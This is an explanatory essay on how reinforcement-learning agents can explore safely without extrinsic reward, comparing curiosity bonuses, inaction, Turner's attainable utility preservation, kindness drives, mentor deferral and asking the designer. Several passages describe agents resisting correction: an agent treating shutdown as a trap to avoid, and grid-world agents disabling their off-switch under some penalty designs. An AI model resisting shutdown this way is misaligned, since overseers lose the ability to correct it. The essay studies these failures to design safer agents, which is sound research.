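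Ring and Orseau expected the threat of death to make a knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous". They also considered an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, and argued that in some worlds it would stop exploring altogether. If an action once deleted its code for a single step, the agent might never try it again, even after the action had become harmless.

An agent can avoid traps for itself and still be unsafe for others. If a person falls down a lift shaft, the agent can go on learning, so the accident doesn't count as a trap. Being permanently switched off does, because the agent would never observe anything again. The same drive that makes it avoid traps therefore also gives it a reason to resist correction.

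### An unlocked room and a moving car

Two cases can show how curiosity compares with more cautious defaults. In the first, a warehouse robot receives reward only for delivering boxes and has no boxes to deliver. It finds a room that its reward function doesn't cover. The room is a cold store for vaccines, someone has left the door ajar, and the robot has no thermometer.

In the second, a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second when it reaches a road where its extrinsic reward is undefined. The road ahead bends with a radius of 500 metres.

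A curiosity bonus sends the robot into the room, because everything inside is new. It pushes the door open and flips any switch it finds to learn what the switch does, and the vaccines get warm and spoil. Losing the vaccines doesn't trap the robot, so even an ideal information-seeker would have no reason to be careful.

A driving agent that seeks information has a reason to avoid a crash that would wreck its car, but it has no such reason to avoid hitting a cyclist if the car would survive. One that seeks novelty might drive close to the edge of the road, much as the game agents stayed close to the skull, because it would have seen few near misses and would therefore earn a large bonus for them.

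### Doing nothing

A robot in a vaccine cold store can avoid causing damage by staying still, and its designer can still give it new instructions. But if the door is already ajar, the vaccines may spoil because the robot did nothing to close it.

In the car, doing nothing means holding the controls still as the road curves. The car drifts about 0.9 metres from its path after one second and 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, after two. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also contrasts a cleaning robot, for which inaction is often safe, with a car on a highway, for which it probably means a crash. The paper calls finding safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

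Experts can design a fallback policy they know is safe, though this can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of a helicopter that switches to hovering when it flies too fast or too close to the ground. A self-driving car might stay in its lane, slow down and pull over. That is a much better default than inaction, but someone has to work out in advance what counts as safe for each machine.

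### Penalising side effects

An agent can also do something while keeping its effects small. Turner developed a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent estimates how well it could do on each of them. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes these estimates:

r = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / scale.

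R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on extra reward i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the agent could earn 10 on one extra reward and 20 on another after doing nothing, but 4 and 22 after pushing a crate into a corner. The changes are 6 and 2, or 8 in total, and the rewards after doing nothing add up to 30. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is therefore 0.67 · 8/30, or about 0.18. The idea is that an agent that can still pursue many random goals can probably also still pursue the one its designer wanted.

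Turner tested several versions in five small grid worlds. The agent could cause trouble by getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Version | Tests failed |
| --- | --- |
| Full method, planning several steps ahead | None |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
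| Comparison one step ahead only | Off-switch |
| Comparison with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| Comparison with never having acted | Vase |
| Penalty only for losing ability | Off-switch |

The failures depend heavily on what the agent compares the present with. An agent that compares it with the starting state treats every change as a side effect, so it has a reason to stop the pallet. An agent that compares it with a world where it never acted has a reason to break the vase after collecting the reward for saving it, because the vase would have broken in that world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that a similar penalty had both problems.

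The off-switch is a problem when the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose one of the extra rewards gives 1 for every step the agent is on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the real choice is between running for ever and shutting down. The version that penalises only losses fails because staying on increases what the agent can do.

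The full method did well in all five worlds, and in a test with a learning agent, five random extra rewards were enough. But the method is designed to moderate an agent that has a task. Where R is zero, the agent can do no better than avoid the penalty, and it can always do that by doing nothing. The robot therefore stays out of the cold store, but it also has no reason to close the door, because that would be a change too.

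In the car example, if doing nothing leads to a crash, the comparison gives crashing no penalty and counts steering round the bend as a large side effect. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses the same example for a related comparison, with what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. Replacing ∅ with an expert's safe fallback would fix this, but most of the safety would then come from the fallback.

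A designer could combine the penalty with a curiosity bonus, so that the robot looks around the cold store without touching much. The weights would then matter again, even in a reward-free region. The penalty also covers only changes that affect the extra rewards. If these depend only on what the robot can sense, it won't be penalised for warming the vaccines. Turner expects that a few extra rewards related to an agent's work would make it more careful when it can't observe everything, but this is speculation.

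### A built-in drive to help

None of these defaults gives the robot a reason to close the door. A drive to help other people could. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes giving AI models an intrinsic motivation for kindness, which he defines as maximising another individual's reward. His algorithm would train a language model in four steps:

1. The model replies to a message.
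2. It then writes the other person's next message itself.
3. The program swaps the names, so that the model takes the other person's place.
4. The model trains on the reward it would have received in that position.

Hewson does not report an experiment. He points out that the model would assume other people share its goals, "which will be far from the truth". A robot that values delivering boxes might therefore try to help by carrying the vaccines to the loading bay. Under the proposal, the model also considers only the person it is dealing with. In the car, an agent concerned only with its passenger might ignore the cyclist and take the bend too fast because the passenger is in a hurry.

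*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines a drive to help with a side-effect penalty. It compares each action with doing nothing for one step, as Turner does, but penalises only negative effects. This seems sensible because a helper should be free to improve things. But Turner's agents disabled their off-switch when penalised only for losses, so the design would need testing for the same problem.

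A designer who rewarded the robot for how much control people have over their future would still have to decide whose control counts. Someone in the warehouse, for example, might want the option of taking vaccines home.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about the world and about the mentor's habits if the mentor took over. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. When the mentor doesn't take over, Mentee chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward.

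If Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted, its chance of deferring to its mentor provably goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Under the same condition, its expected reward also provably becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and may exceed it. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designer must trust them not to cause the disasters that matter, so an agent learning to fly a plane would need a pilot as its mentor.

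In the experiment, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three times in four, while an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and the posterior-sampling agent, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor's knowledge gave Mentee a large advantage, so the experiment mainly shows that a little help from an informed mentor can be very valuable.

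Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it acts on its own, it may still enter a trap because it has drawn the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a stricter agent, which takes an action in a state only if it has seen its mentor take that action there. Cohen and colleagues explain that this works when the agent can fully observe a world with a finite number of states, but not in worlds where a state may never recur.

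Alternatively, a mentor can watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and they might not recognise it if an agent started to carry it out.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) use a similar mentor to limit an agent's ambitions. Under a further assumption, their agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world won't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to interfere. Like Mentee, it relies on its mentor less and less.

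In a reward-free region, any policy satisfies Mentee's guarantee of doing as well as its mentor, because every policy earns zero. At first, the robot would probably let a warehouse worker take over at the cold store, and the worker would close the door. Once the robot had learned what it could about the room and the worker, it would stop deferring and choose between tied actions by an arbitrary rule. A designer could fix this by having the robot imitate the mentor whenever the extrinsic rewards tie, since it would already have learned the mentor's habits.

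For a moving car, a human mentor's behaviour is also a better standard than inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to measure an agent against one that always delegates to a human. By that standard, steering round a bend is normal and crashing is a failure. But a passenger who is reading can't take over within two seconds, so the car would have to learn from human drivers beforehand.

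### Asking what the designer wants

Handing over control gets the robot through one situation, while asking a question could teach it what to do in similar ones. It first has to detect that it needs to ask. Cohen and colleagues list several triggers that researchers have used, such as a high chance of a very low reward or a situation unlike any the agent knows. Another is that the agent's best and worst actions have nearly the same estimated value, as happens in a reward-free region. A curiosity bonus would hide this signal by making some actions look better than others, so the robot should use only its estimates of extrinsic reward for this check.

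The robot also needs a reason to ask, and it has none if it assumes the missing reward is zero. Turner's dissertation frames the problem better, describing a game in which the human tells the AI its objective only after some time. Until then, the AI does best by preparing for a range of plausible objectives.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its designer would want the cold-store door closed, in which case closing it is worth 10, and a 20% chance that closing it would do harm, perhaps by locking someone in, in which case it is worth −20. Closing the door without asking has an expected value of 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 20 = 4. Asking first, and closing the door only when told to, has an expected value of 0.8 · 10 = 8, before subtracting anything for the delay and the designer's time. The robot should therefore ask if that loss is less than 4.

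These numbers need a source, and a robot that has never considered locking someone in won't include that possibility in them. An information-seeking robot might also ask about the door because the answer would teach it something, but its reward would give it no reason to follow the answer.

The car has much less time. At its present speed, it would travel 300 metres during a ten-second exchange with its designer and miss the bend long before the answer arrived. It can still ask, but it needs a safe fallback in the meantime, such as keeping to its lane and slowing down.
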